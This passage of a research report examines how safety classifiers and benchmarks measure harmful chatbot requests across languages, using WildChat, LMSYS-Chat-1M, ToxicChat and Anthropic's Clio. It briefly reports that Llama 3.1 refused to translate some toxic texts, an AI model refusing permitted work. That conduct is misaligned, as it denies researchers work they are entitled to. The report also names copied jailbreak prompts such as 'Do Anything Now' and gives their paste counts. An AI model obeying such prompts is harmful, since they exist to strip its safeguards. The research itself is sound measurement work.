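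The best evidence on real chatbot messages is from LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), a set of 10,166 user messages of which 7.18% are toxic. In Kumar and colleagues' test on this set, OpenAI's filter caught 46.4% of the toxic messages and Google's Perspective API caught only 15.9%. OpenAI's true rate may be lower, because people labelled only 5,634 of the messages. In the first round, LMSYS used Perspective to set aside 4,668 messages with low toxicity scores, and some of those were probably toxic too, given how many toxic messages Perspective missed in the test.

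### Training a filter on real chats

PolyGuard is also the largest attempt to build a filter from the logs. Its training set has 1.91 million samples in 17 languages, including the six most common in WildChat. About 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix, an English collection of mostly artificial prompts and replies. The other 0.43 million come from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The filter labels whether a request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, whether the chatbot refused, and which categories of harm are involved.

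Kumar and colleagues gave each translation in the training set the label of its English original, which several models had agreed on. They labeled the real chats in the set with GPT-4o alone, because Llama Guard 3 performs poorly on multilingual text. They also paid people to check 50 translated samples in each of 16 languages. The checkers' agreement on whether a text was harmful was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed only moderately about the English originals too, so translation was not the main reason for the disagreement. A classifier can't be expected to match human judgments of harm when people disagree about them this much.

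Sex crimes and sexual content were the two most common categories of harm in the real chats, while non-violent crimes and hate were the most common in the artificial prompts of WildGuardMix. A filter trained only on translated test prompts will have had many examples of requests about theft and hacking, and comparatively few of the sexual roleplays that people send.

One would expect real chats to improve the filter, but the results are mixed. These are the average scores of the version built on Qwen2.5, a Chinese open model:

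| Training data | PolyGuard's own translated test (F1) | Other multilingual tests (F1) | Other toxicity and safety tests (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 84.95 | 74.56 | 79.79 |
| Real chats only | 64.69 | 74.63 | 82.26 |
| Both | 83.79 | 74.88 | 81.27 |

Adding real chats to the translations lowered the score on PolyGuard's own test by about a point and raised it by 0.3 and 1.5 points on the two groups of outside tests. For the version built on Ministral, a French model, the gains were at most 0.2 points, and training on real chats alone gave the best results on both groups of outside tests. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the combination is the most robust. That is fair if the filter must also handle translated prompts, but it understates the value of the real chats. Training on them alone worked as well or better on outside tests, with less than a third as many samples.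 The smallest version of PolyGuard was an exception and did worse.

The added chats helped most on ToxicChat, the test that most resembles them. This is encouraging for moderating real traffic, but ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M come from the same organization, and some test messages may have been in the training data.

### Tests written in the language itself

A translated test measures the translation as well as the filter. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *PL-Guard* by having language models generate questions and answers in Polish. They then corrected by hand the labels that Llama Guard had proposed for more than 7,000 of these texts. The final test has 700 harmful texts and 200 safe ones. Three experienced annotators agreed almost perfectly on the first 100 texts (0.92 on the same scale as above). The texts do not come from real conversations, and most are chatbot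 answers rather than requests.

PolyGuard scored 92.4 out of 100 on this test and Llama Guard 3 scored 84.0. Each score is the average of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for safe ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained HerBERT, a small Polish language model, which scored 93.5. HerBERT's main advantage was on messy text. When they added typos, wrong diacritics and swapped letters, Llama Guard 3 fell to 75.3, while a HerBERT trained only on their own data fell from 92.7 to 91.3. People often type Polish without its diacritics, so the results on messy text are probably a better guide to performance on chat than those on clean text.

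They then machine-translated the test into English, and the filters did worse. Llama Guard 3 dropped from 84.0 to 78.6, and GPT-4o-mini, given definitions of the categories, dropped from 85.9 to 79.9. English is surely not harder for these models than Polish, so the translation itself must have lowered the scores. If the same happens in the other direction, tests translated from English exaggerate the weakness of filters in other languages. But when the team translated the WildGuardMix test from English into Polish, Llama Guard 3's score barely changed, from 78.9 to 78.4.

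TextDetox's *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 15 Languages* (2025) covers more languages, but it detects offensive text rather than requests for harmful help. Its F1 is about 91 in English, 90 in Russian and 91 in Japanese, but 65 in Chinese and German, 62 in Arabic and 60 in Italian. The low scores for German and Italian suggest that filters don't work well in all widely used European languages. Some of the variation may come from the test data, which can be harder in some languages than in others.

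### Translating before classifying

Filters tend to do best in English, so a researcher could translate every message into English first. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 17 languages, using texts that people had written and labelled. It measured how well each method ranked toxic texts above harmless ones.

The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best ready-made classifier for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. This comparison favours translation because there were more combinations to choose from, but translation still won in 12 of 16 languages when Bell and colleagues used the same classifier for both methods. It beat classifiers trained on the same kind of data as the test in only three of seven languages. Translation helped more in languages with plenty of online text and good translation systems, so it helps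 least in the languages with the fewest filters.

A model used as a translator may also refuse to translate a message. Bell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, a general chatbot model, declined to translate some of the toxic texts, most often the Thai ones. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language. In a chat log, the messages a translator refuses are more likely than average to be harmful, so dropping them would lower the measured rate of harmful requests.

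Most of the test texts were online comments, and none were in Chinese. Translation may work better for requests for harmful help than for insults, because the steps of a fraud are easier to translate than a slur. This has not yet been tested on chat logs.

### Harmless messages that get flagged

Most of this evidence concerns harmful text that filters miss. Much less is known about how often they flag harmless text, and many tests are poorly suited to measuring this. A filter that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test that reports only recall. OpenAI's score of 99.8% on the Portuguese comments could mean that its filter recognizes Portuguese insults very well, or that it flags too much harmless Portuguese text.

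Krasnodębska and colleagues found a clear failure of this kind when they gave GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, one example of each type of harm and asked it to classify the Polish texts. It did no better than a program that calls every text unsafe. The same model scored 69.0 without the examples, so poor Polish does not fully explain the failure. Someone who used the prompt with examples on a Polish chat log could conclude that nearly all Polish users make harmful requests.

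A classifier could also flag a harmless request because one of its words looks like a rude word in another language. The German word "dick" means "thick" or "fat", and a classifier trained to recognize rude words from English comments might flag a German question about a thick book. Nobody has measured how often this happens in the logs.

A low false positive rate matters here too, as it does for rare languages. Suppose that 3% of the messages in a language are harmful, and that a filter catches half of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It then flags 1.5% of all messages correctly and 1.9% wrongly, for a total of 3.4%. That total is close to the true rate of 3%, but more than half of the flagged messages are harmless, and a researcher would notice this only by reading them.

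### What these errors do to the measured rates

Different recall alone can create a difference between languages. For a simple illustration, take two languages in which 10% of messages are harmful, and a classifier that makes no false flags. Its recall is 80% in the first language and 40% in the second:

| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful messages | 10% | 10% |
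| Recall | 80% | 40% |
| Measured rate | 8% | 4% |

Users of the second language appear half as likely as the others to make harmful requests. If the classifier also wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless messages in that language, the measured rate would rise to 8.5%, and those users would appear slightly more likely than the others to make harmful requests.

With two classifiers, it is possible to estimate how much both missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. In WildChat, Detoxify flagged 3.73 of the 6.05 percentage points of user turns that Moderation flagged, or 62%. If Detoxify catches 62% of all harmful turns, its own 8.12% implies a total of:

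8.12% × 6.05% ÷ 3.73% = 13.2%

This is also only an illustration, because it assumes that neither classifier ever flags a harmless message and that their misses are independent. Both assumptions are probably false.

Zhao and colleagues looked at turns that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, but they do not say how many they checked or in which languages. Given how Detoxify treats the word "stupid", some false flags are almost certain, and they make the estimate too high. If a quarter of the turns that only Detoxify flagged were harmless, the estimate would fall from 13.2% to 11.4%.

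Dependence between the classifiers probably has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate. Both easily catch explicit sexual text and miss polite requests for help with fraud. Language adds to this dependence. If 10% of turns are harmful, half of them in English, and each classifier catches 80% of the English ones and 20% of the rest, then each flags 5% of all turns. Even if their misses are independent within each language group, both flag only 3.4% of turns, and the formula gives 5 × 5 ÷ 3.4, or 7.4%, instead of the true 10%.

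Calculating separately for each language would remove that last error, but would not account for harmful messages that both classifiers miss for other reasons. Speakers of the language have to read a random sample of the messages that neither classifier flagged to find these. If 5% of the unflagged messages are harmful, a sample of 1,000 would put the figure between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%.

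## How much of the harmful traffic is not in English

Almost half of WildChat's turns are not in English, but the non-English share of its harmful messages may be different, because people who write in Chinese, for example, may make harmful requests more or less often than people who write in English. Nobody seems to have published a count of flagged messages by language for either public log. Under plausible assumptions, between 31% and 47% of WildChat's flagged user turns are not in English. The non-English share of truly harmful turns is probably higher, because classifiers tend to miss more harmful messages in other languages.

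### The languages of the two logs

Zhao and colleagues counted the languages of both logs by turn:

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.94% | 78.00% |
| Chinese | 13.38% | 2.46% |
| Russian | 11.61% | 2.77% |
| French | 3.42% | 1.52% |
| Spanish | 2.66% | 2.38% |
| German | 1.30% | 1.54% |
| Other | 14.69% | 11.34% |

Chinese and Russian together make up a quarter of WildChat but only about 5% of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues, who used a different language identifier, found that the most common languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M were English, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish, in that order. Portuguese is part of "Other" in the table, so if the two counts are compatible, it makes up between 2.8% and 11.3% of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

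Other counts of English in LMSYS-Chat-1M are close to 78%. Zeng and colleagues studied 777,453 conversations labeled as English, which are 77.7% of the log. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate language models, found 76.3% English in a sample of 600 conversations. It compared the sample with International Telecommunication Union estimates that 25.9% of the world's internet users speak English and 19.4% speak Chinese. Only 1.8% of the sampled conversations were in Chinese, and Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian had one conversation each. Some Hindi in Latin letters may have gone unrecognized, but the log still offers little evidence about harmful requests in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, three of the world's largest languages.

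A slightly smaller share of the newer WildChat data is in English. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) took the open version of WildChat-4.8M and removed duplicates and everything already in the first large release. Of the 2,110,103 conversations left, 1,016,665 (48%) were in English. The paper then removed English conversations that repeated the same phrases as many others, which left only 247,830 in English. It did not filter the other languages this way, so the English share without repeated requests is unknown. It could be quite different from 48%, since Russian and Vietnamese templates also account for tens of thousands of conversations.

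### From traffic to flagged messages

A language's share of traffic is easy to confuse with its flag rate or with its share of flagged messages. Russian's share of traffic in WildChat is 11.61%. Its flag rate is the percentage of Russian messages that the classifier flags, and its share of flagged messages is the percentage of all flagged messages that are in Russian. This formula links them:

share of flagged messages = share of traffic × flag rate in the language ÷ flag rate in the whole log

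Russian makes up 11.61% of WildChat's user turns. OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of all user turns, or roughly 160,000. If it flagged Russian turns at the same rate, they would make up 11.61% of the flagged turns, about 18,500. If it flagged them at half that rate, they would make up 5.8%. So we could not conclude anything about Russian speakers from a low number of flagged Russian turns without also knowing how much of the log is in Russian.

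The same reasoning gives a range for all the non-English languages together. Suppose that their combined flag rate is half the English one. Their share of WildChat's flagged turns is then:

(47.06% × 0.5) ÷ (52.94% + 47.06% × 0.5) = 31%

Other assumptions give other shares:

| Non-English flag rate compared with English | Non-English share of flagged turns, WildChat | Non-English share of flagged turns, LMSYS-Chat-1M |
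|---|---|---|
| One eighth | 10% | 3% |
| Half | 31% | 12% |
| Equal | 47% | 22% |
| Double | 64% | 36% |

The most plausible range for WildChat is from half the English level to equal to it, mainly because several large European languages score between 40% and 80% of the English level in the one study that compares them. But that study leaves out Chinese and Russian, which make up more than half of WildChat's non-English turns, so the true figure could well be outside this range.

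### What it would take to get a real count

According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full*, every message comes with its detected language and a label for whether it is toxic, so anyone with access to the full version could calculate a flag rate for each language. Zhao and colleagues report flag rates for WildChat as a whole, by month and by category of harm, but not by language. Zheng and colleagues report flagged conversations in their own log only by category and by model. Kumar and colleagues labelled real chats from both logs for harm when they built the PolyGuard filter, but they do not break the results down by language either.

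*sharetrawl*, the collection of publicly shared chats, also has labels for both language and harm. Two models scored 243,997 whole conversations, of which 14,998 (6.15%) counted as harmful. *sharetrawl* reports this rate by platform, from 2.28% for Perplexity to 10.37% for Grok. Three platforms run by Chinese companies, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen, have a combined rate of 7.5%, but people use them in many languages, so this is not a rate for Chinese. The harm labels also measure something different from WildChat's, with misinformation by far the most common category (12,564 conversations).

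For LMSYS-Chat-1M, one could try to work out the non-English rate by subtraction. Zeng and colleagues found that OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.65% of the English user turns, while Zhao and colleagues give 3.08% for user turns in all languages. With English at 78% of turns, the rate for the other languages would be:

(3.08% − 0.78 × 3.65%) ÷ 0.22 = 1.1%

The implied non-English rate would be less than a third of the English rate, but this estimate is too imprecise to use because the 3.08% comes from a sample of only 1,000 examples. If these were conversations of about two turns each, the true overall rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 3.8% because of sampling error alone. The non-English rate could then be anywhere from zero to 4.3%, and the top of that range is above the English rate.

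### Creo's study of 28 European languages

Creo's comparison of 28 European languages, which combines the two logs, is the closest thing to a table by language. After Creo dropped conversations with very short opening messages or no moderation scores, 781,376 remained. Russian is not among the 28 languages, and Creo does not explain why. Chinese was outside the study's scope.

Creo did not calculate flag rates. OpenAI's classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1 in each of 11 categories, such as hate or violence. Creo took the highest of the 11 scores and averaged it over the user messages in each language:

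| Mean highest score | Languages |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | English, Catalan, Dutch, Swedish |
| 0.04 | French, German |
| 0.03 | Danish |
| 0.02 | Spanish, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Slovak, Slovenian |
| 0.011 to 0.014 | Czech, Galician, Hungarian, Latvian, Romanian |
| 0.005 to 0.009 | Bulgarian, Croatian, Finnish, Greek, Maltese, Norwegian, Ukrainian |
| Below 0.003 | Estonian, Irish, Lithuanian |

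The scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a mean of 0.05 is roughly what would result if 5% of messages scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0. But the same mean could also come from many messages with middling scores, none high enough to be flagged. The mean score for English is about two and a half times that for Spanish and about eight times that for Ukrainian, which is 0.006. The ratio of English to Spanish could be anything from just under two to almost four, because Creo rounds most of the larger means to two decimals.

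Creo also tested which differences between languages were larger than chance would produce, using the average of the 11 scores instead of the highest. English differed significantly from Greek, Italian, Polish, Portuguese, Romanian, Spanish, Swedish and Ukrainian, but not from Dutch, French or German. Most comparisons between the smaller languages were not significant, possibly just because they had too few conversations. Finnish, for example, has a mean of 0.007, a seventh of the English mean, but the difference was still not significant.

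### Different behaviour or a weaker classifier

Creo suggests three possible causes: cultural background, the structure of the languages, and bias in the toxicity labels. The amount of harmful traffic depends on whether speakers of some languages really make fewer harmful requests or the classifier misses them.

The whole difference between English and Spanish could arise because the classifier misses more harmful content in Spanish. Kumar and colleagues' tests implied that OpenAI's 2024 model had a recall of 70% in English and 50% elsewhere on one set of prompts, and 41% and 13% on the other. At those rates, equally harmful traffic would get between 1.4 and 3.2 times as many flags in English. These recall figures come from translated test prompts and are averages over several languages, so this explanation is possible for Spanish but not proven.

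The eightfold difference between English and Ukrainian is harder to explain by a gap in recall. The gap would have to be much larger than either test suggests, although the older classifier that labelled the logs may have had a gap that large.

The order of the languages also doesn't fit the explanation that the classifier simply gets worse as languages get smaller. Catalan scores 0.05 and Spanish 0.02, although the two are closely related and Spanish has far more text for a classifier to learn from. Swedish scores 0.05 and Norwegian 0.0066, and it is hard to believe either that the classifier is seven times as sensitive in Swedish or that Swedes are seven times as likely to ask a chatbot for something harmful.

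Small samples are a better explanation for these pairs. Another part of Creo's study covers only conversations in which the user wrote at least twice. It includes 194,132 conversations in English but only 317 in Dutch, 211 in Swedish, 117 in Catalan and 75 in Norwegian. With so few, a couple of users who engage in erotic roleplay could determine a language's result. English messages mislabelled as one of these languages could also raise its score.

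There is little evidence on whether people use chatbots differently in different languages. Creo compared the topics of opening messages across languages and found that they overlapped almost completely, which suggests that people use chatbots for similar things whatever language they write in. But harmful requests are only a few percent of messages, so even if they were much more common in some languages than in others, the difference would hardly show up in a comparison of all topics.

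Combining the logs also mixes differences between languages with differences between websites. OpenAI's classifier flagged about twice as large a share of user turns in WildChat as in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In *ShareChat* (2025), another collection of publicly shared conversations, it flagged 2.9%. The flagged share can therefore differ almost as much between websites as between English and Spanish. If most of the Portuguese conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Portuguese is the second most common language, its low score may reflect the site more than the speakers. Comparing languages within each log would remove this problem.

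One could test the classifier directly by translating a sample of flagged English messages into Ukrainian and counting how many it still flags. Without such a test, the score differences between languages in Creo's results do not show that the users differ.

To allow for lower recall outside English, one can divide each group's flagged turns by its recall. With the figures above, and assuming no false flags, the non-English share of WildChat's harmful user turns would be:

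| Non-English share of flagged turns | Recall 70% in English, 50% elsewhere | Recall 41% in English, 13% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 38% | 58% |
| 47% | 55% | 74% |

This is an illustration, since nobody has measured recall by language on the logs. It shows that most of the harmful messages may not be in English even if most of the flagged ones are.

### Heavy users, copied prompts and scripts

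All these figures count messages, so users who send more messages have more effect on them. If a language had 26,000 user turns, about 1% of WildChat, and 780 of them (3%) were flagged, one more user who sent 1,000 flagged messages would raise the flag rate to 6.6%. The same user would make no visible difference to the English rate.

In the open version of WildChat-4.8M, 3,099 IP addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the data. Hicke and Tomlinson removed these addresses before their analysis because each was linked to more than 161 conversations or to more than three countries, states or languages. Some were probably shared networks rather than single users. The open version contains no flagged conversations, so it is unclear whether harmful requests are equally concentrated.

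Copied jailbreak prompts can also inflate the English count. Zhao and colleagues found that users pasted the seven most common ones 9,845 times. "Do Anything Now" was pasted 2,337 times by 531 users, and "EroticaChan" 883 times by 88 users. All seven prompts have English names. If their texts are in English too, a Russian speaker who pastes one and then continues in Russian adds a flagged turn to the English count.

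Automated scripts, by contrast, usually lower a language's flag rate. If a script sends thousands of harmless Russian requests, the Russian flag rate falls even if people who write in Russian behave as before. Zheng and colleagues also found groups of near-identical messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and suspected that scripts had sent them.

Counting users instead of messages avoids much of the distortion caused by a few heavy users. If 100 of a language's 2,000 users have sent at least one flagged message, the share is 5%. One more user with 1,000 flagged messages would raise it only to 5.05%. The share of users is also closer to what most people mean when they ask whether speakers of one language make more harmful requests than speakers of another.

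The simplest version of this measure, the share of users with at least one flagged message, is skewed because people who write more have more chances to be flagged. If every message has a 3% chance of a flag, 6% of users who send two messages will have at least one, compared with 46% of users who send twenty. A language whose users send more messages would therefore look more harmful even if its messages were flagged at the same rate. Averaging each user's flag rate is better because it counts everyone equally.

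Researchers need to know which messages come from the same person. WildChat has scrambled IP addresses, but these are an imperfect substitute for user identifiers. One person can use several addresses, and several people can share one. LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers at all, as Zeng and colleagues point out, so researchers can only count each distinct text once. In a search of the English user turns for typical jailbreak phrases, removing duplicates reduced 6,403 matches to 2,199 distinct texts. But removing duplicates doesn't help with a heavy user who writes something new each time.

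### What Anthropic found in its own traffic

Companies could measure the non-English share of harmful traffic much better than outside researchers can, since they have far more conversations and know which account each one belongs to, but they publish little about it. Gupta and colleagues note that recent usage reports by two companies do not mention erotic or pornographic content, though they may count it under a broader category such as content creation. In WildChat, sexual content is the largest category of flagged messages, so leaving it out would remove most of what the classifier flags.

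The most detailed public account is *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a system, also called Clio, that Anthropic uses to study conversations with its chatbot Claude without having staff read them. A model labels each conversation with attributes such as its topic and language. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group that leave out private details. On 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, and Tamkin and colleagues say accuracy stayed high across languages.

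One paper used Clio to analyze a million conversations on Claude.ai from free users and individual subscribers, but not business customers. Some topics were more common outside English, including economics, anime and manga, and care for the elderly, which came up especially often in Japanese and Chinese. These topics are harmless, and the paper's main text gives no rate of harmful requests for any language. But the results suggest that people's interests vary more by language than Creo's topic comparison implies. The two findings are compatible, because a topic can be twice as common in Japanese as in English and still be a tiny share of conversations in both.

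Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating of each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers flagged. The two mostly matched, with a correlation of 0.71. Among the mismatches, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

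This is evidence from real traffic that a filter misses harmful requests involving more than one language. However, the paper does not identify the languages or the cause of the failures. The classifiers may have had trouble with text in other languages, or they may have treated translation as harmless whatever the text was about. They also missed many requests that did not involve translation. They flagged 60% of a group of conversations asking for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and only 31% of a group of unconstrained roleplays on sensitive themes. All these comparisons use another model's judgment as the standard, and that model may also be less reliable in some languages.

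### Why misuse cases do not give a rate

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also publish reports about misuse they have found and stopped, and some of these mention the language the operators wrote in. The *Clio* paper describes three cases of misuse but doesn't name the languages. In one, many accounts generated search keywords on the same topic. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit roleplay. In the third, several accounts resold access to Claude. Anthropic removed all of these accounts.

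The roleplay case also shows that counting accounts can overstate the number of people, since one operator running a hundred accounts would be counted as a hundred people. Individual conversations did not reveal the connection between the accounts, which Anthropic found only by grouping similar conversations from different accounts.

The share of a company's published abuse cases that involve a language is not the share of harmful traffic in that language, because a list of cases gives every operation the same weight. If the operators of four out of ten listed operations wrote in Chinese, it would not follow that 40% of harmful traffic is in Chinese, since one operation may have sent a hundred messages and another a hundred thousand. The list also leaves out the many individuals who ask for something harmful once or twice and never become a case.

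The list also depends on where investigators look. A team that focuses on foreign influence campaigns will find more operators who write in Chinese, Russian or Persian than one that focuses on fraud against Americans. Language is also a clue to where an operator is based, so investigators have more reason to mention Russian in a report than English. No list includes operations the company failed to detect, which may be more common in languages its classifiers handle badly.

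Case reports can show that people misuse a chatbot in a certain language and how they do it, but even a complete list of cases would not give a flag rate, because that also requires the total number of messages in each language. Four cases would be a much higher rate in a language with 1% of a company's traffic than in one with 30%. To show how common misuse is, a company would have to publish the number of messages and flagged messages in each language, along with its classifiers' recall in each. Anthropic could probably produce both counts with Clio, which already records the language of each conversation and can display safety scores for each group.

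## Natural, locally written and translated test prompts

Researchers have no published counts of harmful requests by language, so most of what they know about chatbot safety outside English comes from test prompts. Papers call almost all of these tests "multilingual", whether someone in Jakarta wrote the requests or Google Translate converted American ones. A chatbot that refuses 300 American requests translated into Indonesian may still answer the harmful requests that Indonesians actually make, which the test didn't include.

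### Five origins

Prompts in other languages differ in who decided what to ask and who chose the words:

| Kind of prompt | Who decided what to ask | Who chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| Real request from a chat log | A user, for their own purposes | The same user |
| Locally written | A native speaker, for the test | The same speaker |
| Localized | Usually an English-speaking test writer | Someone who adapted the places, laws, slang and customs |
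| Professionally translated | Usually an English-speaking test writer | A translator |
| Machine-translated | Usually an English-speaking test writer | Software |

Most test sets combine several of these kinds of prompts. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), 27 of them for safety. Of the 37, eight use only native text, two use only translations from English, two use only machine-generated text, and the other 25 mix methods.

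Even trained readers find it hard to say how native a benchmark is. Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks on this, and Wu then independently scored 12 of them. Their agreement was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They blamed vague definitions in their scoring guide and later made them more precise.

### Where the well-known sets belong

MultiJail, one of the two translated sets in the filter tests above, has 315 English prompts and their translations into nine languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. People translated the prompts, according to *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies. Mustafa and Wu credit the set with some review by native speakers but score it zero for cultural adaptation. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin,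 Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of two benchmarks for comparing training methods. XSafety, the other translated set, comes from *All Languages Matter* (2023) and also covers ten languages. Some of its prompts test "commonsense safety", where nothing in the text is openly violent and the model has to work out that someone could get hurt.

Machine translation makes much larger sets possible. *SEALGuard* (2025) translated 29,604 English prompts into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, for a total of 296,040 prompts. The set still contains only 29,604 different requests, none of which originated in Southeast Asia. On a smaller scale, *MPO* (2025) ran 100 English examples through Google Translate to compare models' safety in six languages.

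*RTP-LX* contains all three kinds of prompt. De Wynter, Watts and colleagues took 1,000 English prompts from text on Reddit and hired professional translators to build a set in 28 languages. They encouraged the translators to replace American references with the closest local equivalent, so George Washington became Toussaint Louverture in the Haitian version. The researchers don't know how often the translators did this, partly because the translators thought many references, such as Donald Trump, needed no replacement. Much of the set may therefore be plain translation.

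They also collected 50 to 100 hand-written prompts for each language other than English. The prompts had to contain no swearing, be hard to translate into English, and be able to draw a reply that would offend a native speaker. One of the Thai examples is a bland question about what a monarch does, which is sensitive because criticizing the royal family can be a crime in Thailand.

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, searched over 100 million web documents in 17 languages and split the ones they selected in half. The model gets the first half as a prompt and has to continue it. The prompts are natural in that people wrote most of the texts for their own purposes, but they were writing to other people on the web, not to a chatbot. The set can therefore show whether a model continues a hateful Polish rant with more hate, but it gives little evidence of whether the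 model refuses a Polish request for help with fraud.

About 17% of the 425,000 prompts are machine translations rather than natural text. Jain and colleagues found almost no toxic text in nine of the languages, including Arabic, French and Polish, because one of the web collections had already dropped pages with swear words. They filled the gap with an average of about 8,000 translated prompts per language. The most toxic quarter of each language's set has only 6,250 prompts, so a large part of the most toxic material in those nine languages is probably translated.

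Native speakers have written or collected several newer sets. Röttger and colleagues single out the Aya red-teaming set as a possible model because its makers involved local people and wrote for the cultural context of each language. Mustafa and Wu describe AraSafe, with 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, and BengaliMoralBench, for which 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items on topics that include etiquette during power cuts. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) covers seven Southeast Asian languages, and native speakers wrote or checked every sample.

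Much of the natively written material for India and Africa was made for hate speech detection. The Indian HASOC project covers Assamese, Bengali and Bodo, and AfriHate has about 75,000 items in 15 African languages. Such text can test a moderation classifier, but it wasn't written as requests to a chatbot. *SEA-SafeguardBench* makes the same objection to RabakBench, a set from Singapore whose prompts originated in online forums.

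The table excludes machine-generated prompts because a model determines both their content and their wording. For *SEA-Guard* (2026), a safety filter for Southeast Asia, 32 native speakers each checked 100 samples of machine-generated training data. They rated 79.5% of the samples as high quality, 12.3% as correctly labeled but with borderline writing, and 8.2% as poorly written with unreliable labels.

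### How English the tests are

The open safety datasets that developers most often report results on are all in English. Röttger and colleagues examined 29 releases of leading models as of July 2024. Developers reported results on TruthfulQA for eight releases, on BBQ for six, and on AnthropicRedTeam, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts for three each. They also ran private tests for 11 of the releases, and the languages of those tests are mostly unknown.

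The standard sets of harmful requests are English too, and small. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, JBB-Behaviors has 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones, and XSTest, which also checks for needless refusals, has 450. Researchers keep reusing such sets. Of the 59 datasets from 2024 in Röttger and colleagues' review, 34 took some or all of their prompts from older ones, so topics an American writer chose in 2022 can end up in a Thai test years later.

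*The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found the same imbalance in a review of nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. The gap between work on English and work on other languages was large and grew over the period. The review selected papers whose abstracts contain "safe" or "safety", so it will have missed some that mention only toxicity or bias.

Studies that cover languages other than English concentrate on a few of them. Krasnodębska and colleagues counted 111 languages in the datasets they reviewed. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear in one each. Russian ranks seventh, although it is the third most common language in WildChat, so the choice of test languages does not match how often people use them with chatbots.

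Mustafa and Wu found that nine of the ten general ability benchmarks they reviewed focus mainly on low-resource languages (those with little digital text and few tools), compared with only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks. Native speakers have evidently been able to build tests in these languages, but most of those tests don't cover safety.

### The language filter in ToxicChat

Even a test made from real traffic can end up almost entirely in English. ToxicChat, the set of 10,166 real user messages from the filter tests above, comes from the public demo of the Vicuna chatbot between March 30 and April 12, 2023. While cleaning the data, Lin, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, removed the non-English messages, saying there were too few of them. More than 99% of the remaining messages are in English. The four researchers who labelled the messages were all fluent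 in English and would have needed help with the other languages.

ToxicChat's description of its non-English messages as "too few" is a little surprising. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, where nearly half of the conversations are also with Vicuna, 22% of turns are not in English. If the share was similar in those two weeks, the language filter removed about 2,900 messages and kept 10,166. That would be too few to study Polish or Thai separately, but enough for a first look at non-English messages as a group. Toxicity filters' scores on ToxicChat therefore apply only to real English messages.

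### What translation changes

A harmless request shows the changes well. Suppose an American types "how do i get out of jury duty without getting in hot water lol", and a researcher wants it in German:

| Version | German text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, milder | Wie kann ich von der Geschworenenpflicht befreit werden, ohne Schwierigkeiten zu bekommen? | How can I be exempted from jury duty without getting into difficulties? |
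| Translation, stronger | Wie kann ich mich der Geschworenenpflicht entziehen, ohne Schwierigkeiten zu bekommen? | How can I evade jury duty without getting into difficulties? |
| Localized | wie komm ich ums schöffenamt rum ohne ärger zu kriegen | how do i get around serving as a lay judge without getting in trouble |

Slang is the first thing that translation removes from a test prompt. In German, "in hot water" becomes the neutral "Schwierigkeiten" ("difficulties"), and "lol" disappears. In a harmful request, the lost word might be a street name for a drug or a euphemism that is new to a filter. The translation then uses the plain term, which makes the request easier to recognize than the one a user would type.

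Next, the sentence becomes formal, with capital letters, a comma and a question mark, which can change the result of a test. Mustafa and Wu report that in IndoSafety, a test set for Indonesian languages, models that looked safe on formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies much more often on colloquial prompts.

Both translations keep the American jury, although Germany has no juries of this kind. Its courts use lay judges, called Schöffen, who sit beside professional ones. A harmful prompt about American gun laws, Social Security numbers or an American minority has the same problem in Hindi or Thai. Replacing the names solves only part of it. CultureGuard, a large training set for filters, replaced the Social Security number with Aadhaar, the Indian identity number, but kept the Western list of harms. IndoSafety has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and distortions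 of Pancasila, the state's founding philosophy. Translating an English set that never mentions these topics won't add them.

Finally, the translator has to decide what the user wants. "Get out of" a duty can mean either asking to be excused or dodging it. German has a separate verb for each, so the translated prompt will sound either more innocent than the original or less.

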